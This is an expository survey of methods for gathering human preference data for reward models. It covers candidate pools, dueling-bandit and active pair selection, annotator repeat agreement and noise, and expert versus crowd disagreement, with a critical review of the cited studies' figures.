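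Pukdee and colleagues also recommend choosing the pool of responses to suit the task. The learned gap between two responses grows with the share of the pool that ranks between them, so a pool meant for separating harmful responses from acceptable ones should contain many mediocre ones. In a test on safety data with N = 4, adding lower-scoring responses improved accuracy, and adding higher-scoring ones reduced it substantially.

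The analysis behind this advice assumes that everyone agrees on the quality of a response. With religious and secular replies, the best response depends on who is choosing, so the calculation of N doesn't carry over directly. Drawing more responses makes a rare value more likely to appear, but slowly. If 4% of replies are traditional, 16 separate draws include at least one about 48% of the time, still below the 60% that joint requests achieved with four responses.

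### Clear answers or realistic replies

Contrasting responses make a choice easier and more informative, as they did when the investigator placed two candidates well to either side of a query point. But a model told to write contrasting responses may produce replies that no chatbot would normally give. The survey suggests that people notice this. Participants chose Llama's default response 35% of the time in India, 45% in Brazil, 51% in France, 53% in Italy and 61% in the United States. Random choice would give 25%. The default usually shared its values with one of the three other responses. If Americans split their remaining choices evenly among those three, they preferred the default to the response with similar values by almost five to one. Values can't explain that difference, but the default may have been more natural or helpful.

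Artificial phrasing can also carry over into the adapted model. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a user asked whether organic food is healthier than genetically modified food. The smaller Llama, which had been shown ten secular-rational choices from joint requests, began its answer with "From a critical and nuanced perspective" and later called itself a critical thinker. For the dataset itself, the researchers instructed the model to avoid such openings.

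A less visible problem is that a reward model trained mainly on strong contrasts may separate religious from secular consolation very well but be poor at choosing between two secular replies. The ordinary replies it scores during a chatbot's training will often resemble one another, like the four that began "Of course!". Including the default in the first turn helps because it gives the reward model some ordinary replies to learn from.

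Asking for replies with different values also doesn't guarantee that they will differ in other ways. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reanalyzed 3,144 English choices from Community Alignment to see whether people favored replies that agreed with them. In 68% of the resulting pairs, the chosen and rejected replies were equally agreeable. The chosen reply was more agreeable in 16.5% and less agreeable in 15.7%. This is reassuring about flattery, but a developer who wanted to measure how much people prefer agreement would need candidates that differ more often in how agreeable they are.

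Mixing contrasting and ordinary candidate responses seems safest for now. Zhang and colleagues expect the most meaningful test of their method to come from later work with the dataset. For example, researchers could train a reward model on the contrasting responses and check how well it predicts people's choices between two ordinary ones.

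## Choosing which pairs to ask about, from TREC 2021 to language models

Fifty candidates make 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs. If the investigator only wants to find the best candidate, most of these comparisons are wasted, because just 49 of the pairs include it. A random pair will usually contain two mediocre candidates, or a good one and a bad one whose order is easy to guess.

A dueling bandit algorithm tries to find the best candidate by using the results so far to pick the next pair to compare. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. In the original bandit problem, a gambler plays one machine at a time, sees what it pays and tries to find the best one. In the dueling version, the gambler plays two machines and learns only which paid more. Here the machines are candidates and each duel is a pairwise comparison. Because answers are noisy, "best" has to be defined. A common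 choice is the candidate with the highest Borda score, which is its average chance of beating each of the others.

### The best passage for each search query

Yan, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Human Preferences as Dueling Bandits*, used such an algorithm with crowd workers. The passages they compared came from TREC 2021, that year's round of a long-running evaluation of search systems. Participants had submitted 63 ranked lists of passages for each query, and TREC's assessors had graded passages on a four-point scale. But good search systems now return so many relevant passages that the grades barely distinguish one system from another. Yan and colleagues therefore pooled the highest-graded passages for each of 50 queries and looked for the best passage in each pool. The pools held 5 to 130 passages, with an average of 31.

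The goal was an algorithm that handles ties, rarely repeats a pair, since each repeat needs a new person, and uses a number of comparisons roughly proportional to the size of the pool. The query "Who is Jaffe?" shows why ties matter. One passage describes Nicole Jaffe, who voiced Velma in the Scooby-Doo cartoons, and another describes the actor Taliesin Jaffe. Both are good answers, so an algorithm that repeats a comparison until one side clearly wins could need dozens of annotators for this pair.

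Yan and colleagues simulated four algorithms on 100 candidates, with a limit of 1,000 comparisons. In one test, the candidates had a strict order, and the better one won each comparison 75% of the time. In the other, the top two candidates were equally good, and the remaining 98 were equal to one another. Either of the top two beat any of the 98 with the same probability.

| Algorithm | Found the single best | Found at least one of two best | Comparisons | Most judgements of one pair |
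|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double Thompson Sampling | 12% | 72% | 1,000 | 24 |
| MergeDTS | 11% | 64% | 1,000 | 93 |
| Round-Efficient Dueling Bandits | 14% | 77% | 1,000 | 5 |
| Clarke's algorithm | 50% | 76% | 592–764 | 5 |
| Clarke's algorithm, final round doubled | 51% | 81% | 616–795 | 6 |

Charles Clarke, who published the winning algorithm with two colleagues in 2021, is also an author of this comparison of algorithms. His algorithm had an advantage because researchers mostly developed the others for live search traffic, where comparisons are plentiful, but a limit of 1,000 comparisons is realistic when people make the judgements. The success rates are also generous because they count runs that named the best candidate alongside others, as nearly half the runs of Clarke's original algorithm did.

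The algorithm works in rounds:

1. Pair every candidate with seven others at random.
2. Drop the candidates that lost most of their comparisons.
3. Repeat until nine or fewer remain.
4. Compare every remaining pair and return the candidate with the largest share of wins.

With 50 candidates, the first round takes 175 comparisons and leaves about 25 candidates. The next two rounds take about 88 and 42 comparisons and leave about six candidates, whose 15 pairs are then compared. The total is about 320 comparisons, instead of 1,225 for every pair of the original 50. The best candidate could still be eliminated by chance. If it has a 75% chance of winning each comparison, it survives each round with probability 0.93 and all three with probability 0.80.

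### Ten thousand judgements on Mechanical Turk

Cao and Bayati did not run their search on Mechanical Turk, partly because each question would have depended on earlier answers. Clarke's algorithm largely avoids this difficulty because it needs the results only at the end of a round, so the investigator can send out all of a round's pairs together. Yan and colleagues grouped the pairs into tasks of ten and added three test pairs to each task, each pairing a known good answer with an off-topic passage. They paid workers $2.00 per task.

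They accepted workers in the United States with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 95%. They paid workers who got fewer than 75% of the test pairs right, but discarded their judgements and excluded them from later rounds. This filter is weak for workers who did only one task, because someone clicking at random would get all three of its test pairs right one time in eight.

The study produced 10,697 usable judgements for $3,830, or just under 36 cents each. The algorithm needed 9,713 of them, an average of 194 per query. Judging every pair once would have taken at least 23,800 judgements.

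Yan and colleagues discovered only afterwards that the collection contained exact duplicates. Of the 1,570 passages in the pools, 460 had an identical copy in the same pool, and workers had made 169 judgements between identical texts. The duplicates provided a useful test, because a copy of the winner should do about as well as the winner. In the ten queries where the winner had a copy and the pool was large enough for pruning, 9 of the 12 copies reached the top five. The other three dropped out before the final round, about as many as the 80% survival rate above would predict.

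A more serious problem was that the winners were unstable. The simulations had suggested that a second final round would reduce ties, so Yan and colleagues collected new judgements of every pair in the final pools. The two rounds shared a best passage for only 22 of the 50 queries. The final pools averaged about seven passages, and each round averaged 1.5 winners per query, so even random picks would have matched for about 15 queries. Passages that reach the final round tend to be hard to tell apart, and one or two judgements per pair aren't enough to rank them reliably.

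This may not matter much for ranking search systems. When Yan and colleagues ranked the 63 submissions by how high they placed the winning passages, the order correlated above 0.8 (on a scale where 1 means identical orders) with a ranking based on all the judgements. But both rankings used the same judgements, so some agreement was inevitable.

### Pairing candidates of similar standing

A reward model has to score mediocre replies and not only the best one, so its developers need to learn about the whole range. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, adapt the Swiss system from chess tournaments, in which players meet opponents with similar results so far. Their method, Swiss InfoGain, starts with random pairs. After each round it updates every candidate's rating and favors pairs with a high value of p(1 − p), the measure from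 the Stanford slides, where p is the predicted chance that the first candidate wins. Under the Bradley-Terry model, comparing two evenly matched candidates gives about five times as much information about the gap in their scores as comparing two candidates when one wins 95% of the time.

In simulations with 100 candidates, Swiss InfoGain used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Random pairs with a Bradley-Terry model needed more than 17,500 to estimate the scores better. A formula generated all the answers, with no human or model judges. The baseline may have been too weak, because the published procedure for fitting the Bradley-Terry model stops after 20 small steps. The noise level is also unclear, because the text gives a candidate with a 400-point lead about a 90% chance of winning, but the printed formula gives 73%.

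Bıyık and colleagues pointed out that p(1 − p) is also highest for two identical candidates. The computer may predict 50% because it has little evidence about the pair, in which case it should ask, or because it has good evidence that the two are equal, in which case another answer adds little.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, separate these cases by keeping a range of plausible values for each gap. They measure a pair's remaining uncertainty as half the width of its range minus the size of its estimated gap, and ask about the pair with the most.

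| Pair | Estimated gap | Plausible range | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2.0 | 0.5 to 3.5 | −0.5 |
| C and D | 0.2 | −0.4 to 0.8 | 0.4 |
| E and F | 0.5 | −1.5 to 2.5 | 1.5 |

The method selects E and F first. If that comparison settles which is better, it selects C and D next. A rule based only on the width of the range would select A and B next, although A is already the clear winner. A rule based only on the smallest estimated gap would have started with C and D, although the computer already has more information about that pair.

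The savings can be large in theory. Suppose there are 100 unrelated pairs, 99 with a gap of 1 and one with a gap of 0.1. A rule based on width keeps asking about all of them until it has settled the closest, which takes on the order of 100/0.1² = 10,000 questions. Zhao and Jun's rule takes on the order of 100 + 1/0.1² = 200. (Both figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors.)

They tested the rule on Anthropic's dialogue dataset, using choices annotators had already made. Labels take time to arrive, so the computer picked 50 pairs at a time and updated the model after each batch. Batches make this kind of selection practical, but the computer picks the fiftieth pair without the labels for the other 49, so several pairs may provide almost the same information.

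Over 50 random splits of the data, the rule led to more accurate predictions of held-out choices than random pairs and four other selection rules did. The paper plots the gain over random pairs but doesn't state its size. Choosing the pair with the smallest estimated gap did worse at first, probably because early estimates are poor and pairs that look close may not be, but it almost caught up later. In a second test, each trained model picked the best of eight replies to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two other reward models gave higher scores to the picks from Zhao and Jun's method at all three labeling budgets, although some of the differences could be due to chance.

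### Why close pairs are risky

Near-ties are informative in theory, but people judge them least consistently. If two replies differ by 0.1 in score, annotators choose the better one 52.5% of the time under the Bradley-Terry model. It would take about 1,080 independent answers for the majority to be right with 95% probability, but only one if the scores differed by 3.

The calculations behind near-tie selection already allow for this noise if annotators follow the model, but they are much less reliable if annotators have a bias that the model leaves out. Suppose annotators favor longer replies by an amount worth 0.3 in score, and the worse reply is longer. With a gap of 3, the better reply's chance of being chosen falls only from 95% to 94%. With a gap of 0.1, it falls from 52.5% to 45%, so most annotators choose the worse reply. Selecting near-ties therefore yields many choices that a small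 bias can reverse.

Zhao and Jun aim to predict the winner of every pair, so their method asks many questions about the closest pairs. Even without bias, this effort may not be worthwhile, because a chatbot's user would hardly notice if the reward model put two almost equal replies in the wrong order.

### Choosing wide gaps to train a chatbot

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) gets better results by looking for pairs with large differences in quality. For each prompt, 30 language models write one reply each, which makes 435 possible pairs. A reward model estimates each reply's score and the uncertainty of that estimate, and the computer selects one pair. A language model, rather than a person, then rates both replies from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well they follow instructions. The reply with the higher average becomes the preferred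 one, so the comparison is derived from two ratings.

Melikidze and colleagues propose two selection rules. Double Reversed Thompson Sampling (DRTS) draws a random plausible score for each reply and picks the reply with the highest, then draws new scores and picks the reply with the lowest. DeltaUCB picks the pair in which one reply has the highest chance of beating the other under the most optimistic plausible scores. The table compares them with other rules on the same prompts. The third column shows a chatbot's average gain on four tests over a starting score of 0.506, and the last column shows a reward model's gain over a starting score of 0.290.

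| Rule | Pair selected | Chatbot | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two replies | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | The most uncertain outcome | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson Sampling | Two replies that could be the best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| DRTS | One probably good, one probably bad | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The largest plausible gap | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| DeltaQwen | A large and a small Qwen model | +0.137 | +0.100 |

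Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.008 for the chatbot and 0.02 for the reward model as meaningful. By that standard, both of their rules beat random pairs on both measures. Double Thompson Sampling, one of the dueling bandits that Yan and colleagues rejected, did worse than random pairs on both. It is designed to find the best item, and it did find good replies, but it often paired two strong ones, and the chatbot learned little from the difference between them.

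The saving was greatest for the chatbot, which did better with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the new rules than with 60,000 random ones. This fits Pukdee and colleagues' finding that wide gaps help most when labels are scarce. The saving was smaller for the reward model, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match a full dataset collected without active selection. The savings are partly hypothetical, because the researchers had the judge score every reply in advance to compare the rules.

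DeltaQwen, which came out slightly ahead for the chatbot, uses no annotation. It assumes that the larger of two Qwen models writes the better reply. So a chatbot can improve a great deal from contrasts between strong and weak writing without asking anyone what they prefer. These contrasts help with general competence, but they can't teach a chatbot whether a particular user wants brevity or detail, or religious or secular consolation.

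### When random pairs do as well

Results with real people's labels are less encouraging than those with simulated answers. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compared active and random choice of questions on 12 simulated control tasks, including walking, maze navigation and twirling a pen, using five methods of estimating uncertainty and 60 questions per task. With simulated answers, choosing questions by information gain matched or beat random choice for all five methods. The other two selection rules, based on disagreement between models and on how uncertain the predicted answer was, each did worse than random choice with at least one method.

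With stored labels from crowd workers, none of the methods predicted choices well, and none did better with active than with random choice of pairs. Zhou and Biyik attribute the poor predictions to differences between the workers, because their method assumes a single annotator with one set of preferences. These differences could hurt active choice in particular. If half the workers prefer one movement and half another, the answers stay evenly split, and a rule that selects pairs with uncertain outcomes may keep asking about pairs that no single set of preferences can settle.

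*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) similarly found that none of four selection rules reliably beat random sampling for labeling hate speech on TikTok, whether the labels came from humans or models. That task involves classifying single items, so it is only indirect evidence about comparisons. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) raises the possibility that a strong language model's own replies are already such good training material that careful selection adds little.

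Random pairs are also easier to use, since the investigator can prepare them all in advance and annotators never have to wait for a model to update. An investigator who selects pairs actively could still include some random pairs in each batch. To see whether the selection was helping, the investigator could train one model on the random pairs and another on an equal number of selected pairs, then test both on a separate random set.

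## Asking the same person again

Zhou and Biyik attributed their poor results with crowd workers to differences between the workers. But a single worker can also contradict herself. Researchers can measure this by repeating some questions and calculating repeat agreement, the share of repeated questions on which she gives the same answer. Large preference datasets rarely include this figure because each repeat takes paid time that could go to a new pair.

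### Ten people after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports such a test in a study of how people want a chatbot to use what it remembers about them. Participants had ChatGPT summarize their habits and list their recent queries, then added events from the past month. For each query, one of three models wrote two replies, one with nine of these memories available and one without. One participant had asked when to work on a presentation due the next afternoon. The reply with memories suggested starting at noon, the participant's most productive time, but the participant strongly preferred the other reply. When the models had instructions to use memories where appropriate, people preferred the reply with memories 38.7% of the time and the reply without them 41.9% of the time.

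Participants answered on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. Ten of them returned three days later and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First answer | Same side again | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41% to 74% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60% to 84% |
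| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57% to 77% |

These intervals treat the 75 comparisons as independent, but the comparisons come from only ten people, so the real uncertainty is greater. The interval for slight preferences includes 50%, and the interval for the difference between the two groups runs from about −7 to +37 percentage points. Strong preferences were more repeatable in this sample, as a random utility model predicts, but the sample is too small to establish that they are more repeatable in general.

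The researchers judged the slight preferences too inconsistent and used only the "much better" pairs to train and test their models. This makes sense for testing, because if people often switch sides, even a perfect model of their tastes will get many answers wrong, and the noise can hide real differences between models. But it left 291 of the 821 judgments, so the published accuracy applies only to clear preferences. The retest also contained a larger share of strong preferences than the full dataset. If we weight the two agreement rates by how common each kind of preference was in the full dataset, overall repeat agreement falls to about 65%.

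### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose an annotator has a settled preference on every pair, and each of her answers matches it with probability q, independently of the others. Her two answers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

repeat agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

With q = 0.8 this is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. An agreement of 68% therefore corresponds to 80% accuracy per answer, the figure assumed for the user of the brevity dial. To convert any agreement rate A above 50%, the investigator calculates

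q = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

This gives 71% for slight preferences and 85% for strong ones. The intervals in the table translate to 50–85% and 72–91%.

The conversion assumes that every pair is equally hard. Suppose instead that the annotator is certain about 36% of the pairs and flips a coin for the other 64%. She agrees with herself on all of the first group and half of the second, so her agreement is still 68%, but her average accuracy is 68% rather than 80%. Depending on how difficulty varies, 68% agreement is consistent with any average accuracy from 68% to 80%.

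The study's reward model predicted 72.8% of the strong preferences, which the researchers describe as approaching the repeat agreement of 73.9%. But a perfect model could score higher than that, because repeat agreement compares two noisy answers, whereas a perfect model would compare the person's settled preference with one noisy answer. By the same reasoning as before, such a model would predict between 74% and 85% of the answers, so the reward model could be almost as good as possible or about 12 points short.

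The annotator's two answers may also not be independent. If she remembers her answers to a fifth of the pairs and repeats them, an overall agreement of 68% means she agrees with herself on only 60% of the rest, which implies 72% accuracy. A gap of three days should reduce this problem, but a longer gap gives her more time to change her mind. The participant with the presentation would have given it by then, and might judge the replies differently without being mistaken either time.

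None of the 75 first answers was "about the same", but some of the second answers may have been, and these would count as disagreements. If 18% of the second answers were ties, as in the main study, people chose the same side in about 83% of the remaining cases, which would correspond to 91% accuracy.

A stable bias has the opposite effect and makes answers look better than they are. A lawyer in Yang and colleagues' study who always preferred the longer document would have excellent repeat agreement. In the memory study, extra headings and greater length were the two strongest predictors of choosing the reply with memories, so some of the repeat agreement may come from format.

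### Repeats that nobody planned

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many answers in RLHF data don't express a preference. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when Philip Converse found that some people gave close to random answers when asked the same political questions months apart.

"Eliciting Human Preferences for AI Alignment with Noisy Pairwise Comparisons" looks for inconsistent ratings by the same person in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms, 100 annotators rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The paper uses accidental repeats, which are pairs of similar prompts that the same annotator rated. A program found these pairs by converting each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points, which the paper counts as inconsistent, in 136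 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

Similar prompts are a weak substitute for a retest. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, only 65 had identical replies, and only 44 of those also came from the same model. The replies in the other pairs may have deserved different scores. The 44 cases are better evidence that people contradict themselves, but they can't show how often this happens, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for being inconsistent.

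They sorted these 44 cases into four kinds, each with its own remedy:

| Kind of answer | Cases | Example, with one person's scores | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | 25 | A standard reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Preference made up on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret answers cautiously |
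| Fault in the measurement | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | Fix the question or screen annotators |
| Real preference, not yet settled | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person: 63 and 85 | Train on it, and allow for differences between people |

The remedies are sensible, but the sorting depends heavily on judgement. The researchers asked whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content, and decided that nobody could about a greeting, so they put all 18 greetings and similar exchanges under "no preference". But PRISM users see replies from several models, so someone might score a plain greeting lower when a warmer one appears beside it. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that two causes can produce the same pattern of scores.

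Rewording a question can help show why a person's answers vary. If they vary even when the wording stays the same, the person may have no preference. If they change only with the wording, the person is probably reacting to how the question sounds. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that they considered equivalent. In one pair, both prompts asked for ways to override a reactor's safety systems, and one annotator rated them 100 and 0. Across the three pairs, 16.7% of annotators' ratings differed by more than 30 points.

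This doesn't prove that wording caused the differences, because nobody rated the same wording twice. The reactor prompts averaged 79.6 and 64.7, so one version probably did sound worse. But two questions about finding security flaws in an app had almost equal averages, 48.2 and 49.3, even though 22% of annotators rated them more than 30 points apart. Ordinary noise could explain that pattern just as well as the difference in wording could.

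### What a filter removes

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined how inconsistent annotators affect harm labels. They used language models to group the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each annotator and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of her ratings within the theme / variance expected in random sets of her ratings

A ratio near 0 means she rates prompts on the same theme similarly. A ratio of 1 means her ratings within the theme vary as much as her ratings overall.

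The researchers divided the annotators at the median ratio. On average, the more consistent half rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful than the less consistent half did. The paper's summary mistakenly describes this difference as the shift in mean ratings after filtering. If both halves supplied the same number of ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

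The paper also reports that filtering flips the majority label, harmful or harmless, for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Compared with samples from all annotators, samples from the more consistent half flipped the label for 17 prompts, and samples from the less consistent half flipped it for 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 flips is about 11%. The two counts together come to 18.7%, which may be the source of the published figure. Some labels would also flip by chance, and a comparison with a random half of the annotators would show how many.

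A bigger problem is that an annotator can have a high ratio without contradicting herself. Suppose one annotator rates every prompt about weapons near 95, while another rates them 20, 50 and 80 because she thinks some are more dangerous than others. The second annotator has a higher variance within the theme, so a filter based on this ratio could remove her even though she may be making finer distinctions.

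Filtering out annotators with high ratios would also change which opinions count. They tended to be more permissive, so excluding them makes the labels stricter, whether or not the stricter labels are right. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, politics and other traits explained very little of the ratio, which is some evidence that the filter doesn't disproportionately exclude particular groups. But it can still remove a point of view that people in many groups share. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

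Planned repeats are fairer to people with unusual views because they compare an annotator only with herself. Someone who always prefers religious consolation will pass even if everyone else prefers a secular reply, whereas a filter based on agreement with the majority might exclude her. Repeats can still penalize a thoughtful person who finds a question difficult, so it is better to review a low scorer's answers than to delete them automatically.

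### When noise averages out

Defenders of current practice can reply that random utility models already allow for variable answers by treating someone who chooses A 75% of the time as having a weak preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for preferences that people form on the spot for good reasons. They object that these models do not distinguish weak preferences from absent ones, or from choices that depend on wording and order.

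The first half of that objection seems less serious than the second. Suppose 30% of annotators have no preference and choose at random, while the other 70% choose A with probability 0.9. Together they choose A 78% of the time. The random answers shrink the estimated gap from 2.2 to 1.3, but A still ranks higher. The investigator needs more answers and may underestimate how strongly the other annotators feel.

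Now suppose the 30% without a preference always choose the longer reply, B, while the others choose A 60% of the time. A wins only 42% of comparisons, so the model ranks B higher, and collecting more answers won't correct the ranking. A model could include length or screen position as a separate influence on choice, but only if the investigator suspects that influence and it varies across the comparisons.

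### Repeats, swapped sides and traps

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. For 10,000 judgments at 50 cents each, repeating 5% adds $250 to a cost of $5,000. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per annotator to measure individual consistency, but even 20 are too few to judge one person confidently. If an annotator matches 14 of 20 earlier answers, the 95% confidence interval for their consistency rate runs from 48% to 85%. In the Community Alignment dataset, where the median annotator made 67 comparisons, 5% would be about three repeats. Pooling everyone's repeats gives a much better estimate of noise across the dataset.

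Repeats should also swap the candidates' sides. Otherwise, an annotator who always clicks on the left will appear perfectly consistent, when a swap would make her contradict herself every time. Randomizing the order, as *LLMAdBench* (2026) does in its test of advertising in chatbot replies, keeps this habit from favoring one candidate but doesn't identify the person who has it. *LLMAdBench* also reports a reliability of about 0.97 between random halves of its data, but overall preferences can be this stable even when individuals often contradict themselves.

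A judge can pass a swap test and still be wrong. In the memory study, a GPT-5.2 judge chose the same reply in both orders for 77.7% of pairs, but its combined verdicts matched users' choices only 58.1% of the time. Always choosing the reply without memories would have matched 55.0%.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used all three checks with eight annotators who rated how similar pairs of replies were. Each annotator saw three pairs again, at least 12 items later, with the sides reversed. They rated overall similarity from 1 to 5 in the first round, then rated meaning and form separately in a second round a day later.

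| Rating | Same score on repeat | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Overall similarity | 16 of 24 | 0.33 points |
| Meaning | 19 of 24 | 0.21 points |
| Form | 18 of 24 | 0.25 points |

No repeated rating differed from the original by more than one point. These ratings look far steadier than those in the memory study, but part of the difference comes from counting ratings within one point as agreement. Even two different annotators agreed by that standard 78% to 84% of the time, whereas the memory study would count a one-point change from "slightly better" to "about the same" as a disagreement. The shorter gap between repeats also made answers easier to remember. Still, similarity is probably easier to judge consistently than personal preference, especially since Qiu and colleagues defined every point on the scale and gave worked examples.

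Their traps were pairs of identical replies. Annotators gave the maximum similarity score in 46 of 48 judgments and a 4 in the other two. Traps work differently for preferences, where the right answer is "about the same". If the investigator forces a choice, it takes many answers to identical pairs to detect a habit. Someone who picks the left side in 18 of 20 identical pairs is almost certainly favoring it. Identical pairs are harder to spot than obvious traps where one reply is off topic, but annotators who notice the match may pay closer attention afterwards.

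### Ties, graded scales and response time

A tie option keeps people from having to invent a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend an "unsure" button. Someone who has read both replies and finds them equally good should choose "about the same", while someone who can't assess a technical answer should choose "unsure". The investigator can count a tie as half a win for each reply and leave out the "unsure" responses. Leaving out ties too, as the memory study did, gives the reward model no data on which replies people consider equal.

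Giving people more answer options shows more about how strong their preferences are, but answering takes more thought. In *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), an automated judge compared replies on a five-point scale, while the people checking it chose only A, B or a tie, to keep their task simple. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), a study of how users informally test chatbots, had annotators choose A, B or a tie and then rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Separating the two questions is useful because a person can be confident that one reply is only slightly better. But "much better" and "high confidence" mean different things to different people, so the investigator should check that people repeat their stronger or more confident answers more often when asked again.

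Response time could provide similar information without an extra question. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use a model in which a person gathers noisy evidence until the balance in favor of one candidate reaches a threshold a. If the gap in value is u, then

P(preferred candidate chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2au))

average decision time = (a/u) × tanh(au)

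where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model again. The table sets a to 1 and uses arbitrary units of time. At a gap of 0, where neither candidate is preferred, the average time is a².

| Gap in value | Preferred candidate chosen | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

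Response time adds the most information on easy pairs. People nearly always choose the same candidate whether the gap is 2 or 4, so an investigator would need a great many choices to tell those gaps apart, but the response time differs by a factor of two. For close pairs, a gap of 0.5 changes the choices considerably but hardly affects the response time.

Li and colleagues ran simulations based on three existing datasets. Given the same total time, an algorithm that used both choices and response times misidentified the best candidate less often than one that used choices alone.

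Chatbot replies are a harder case because the model assumes that a person needs the same time to take in every pair of options, and two long replies take longer to read than two short ones. An annotator may answer slowly only because there is a lot of text. She may also answer fast because she has a strong preference or because she didn't read the replies, which is why Ghafouri and colleagues advise reviewing unusually fast answers. An investigator could show both replies first and start timing when the annotator says she has finished reading, but many people will have made up their minds by then.

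## When annotators disagree with each other

Annotators who would each give the same answers if asked again can still disagree with one another. If three people prefer one reply and two prefer the other, the investigator has to decide what a reward model should learn from the pair. The right treatment depends on why they disagree. Few public datasets help explain the disagreement, because most include one verdict per pair and omit the individual answers.

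### Experts and crowd workers in MultiPref

MultiPref, a dataset from the Allen Institute for AI, keeps every annotator's answer. Two crowd workers and two experts judged each of its 10,461 pairs of replies from six language models. The experts had a graduate degree in a relevant field, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). All four annotators used a five-point scale with a tie in the middle.

In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) found that the two experts judging a pair gave different verdicts 50.1% of the time, although the dataset's creators had assumed that people within each group do not vary. Two experts who disagree have no majority verdict to compare with the crowd workers', so Jha's main analysis uses only the 2,885 pairs on which the experts agreed with each other and the crowd workers did too. The two groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs: they named opposite winners on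 9.2%, and only one group called a tie on 14.4%. The figures were similar for MT-Bench, an older benchmark, where Jha compared its creators' verdicts with those of experts they had recruited. Across 246 pairs, the verdicts differed on 30.5% and named opposite winners on 8.5%.

When Jha included the split groups, the reversal rate ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how the splits were resolved. The 29.8% comes from counting a split group as choosing reply A whenever any member chose A, a rule that itself creates many of the reversals. The 2.5% comes from treating every split as a tie. It is based on practically the same 265 or so reversed pairs as the 9.2%, but as a share of all 10,461 pairs.

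None of these figures shows that expertise matters. If all four people came from the same population and each chose the better reply 80% of the time, the two groups would still pick opposite winners on about 11% of the pairs where both were unanimous. Jha could have tested whether expertise matters by regrouping the same four people, with one expert and one crowd worker in each group, and counting the reversals again, but reports no such check. If the rate stayed near 9.2%, expertise would explain none of it.

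### Why the ranking stayed the same

Jha also ranked the six models by their average share of wins, and the experts' verdicts produced the same order as the crowd workers'.

For example, suppose experts compare models X and Y on 100 prompts and prefer X on 55. Crowd workers reverse nine of these verdicts, five that favored X and four that favored Y. X now has 54 wins, only one fewer than before. If all nine reversals had gone against X, it would have fallen to 46 wins, behind Y. When reversals don't consistently favor either model, their net effect grows only with the square root of their number. In 1,000 comparisons, 92 reversals would typically change X's total by about ten wins, or one percentage point.

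Such a change is more likely to affect the ranking when the models are close together. Jha's six models had gaps of 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 percentage points between neighbors. Switching from experts to crowd workers moved individual models by −2.1 to +2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Two neighbors swap places if the difference between their shifts exceeds the gap between them, and that difference has a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. The pair with a gap of 0.8 therefore had a 38% chance of swapping, but did not swap.

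If ten models were spread evenly over the same range, neighbors would be 2.2 points apart, and each of the nine neighboring pairs would have about a 20% chance of swapping. If we treat the pairs as independent, the chance of at least one swap is 1 − 0.801⁹, or about 0.86, and with 20 models a swap is practically certain.

The 0.86 is a rough figure. With the real models' actual gaps, the method behind it gives about 62%, whereas Jha got 28% by resampling the real comparisons. Jha supports the method by noting that it also gives 28% for six evenly spaced models, but the real models are not evenly spaced, so this match doesn't really confirm the method. Still, more models in the same range must mean smaller gaps, which are easier to reverse.

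The shifts are also better evidence of a difference between the groups than the reversals. By a rough calculation, random differences between individuals would move each model by about one point, compared with the 1.9 points Jha measured. The experts and crowd workers probably differ slightly on average, although a few prolific annotators with strong tastes could produce the same result.

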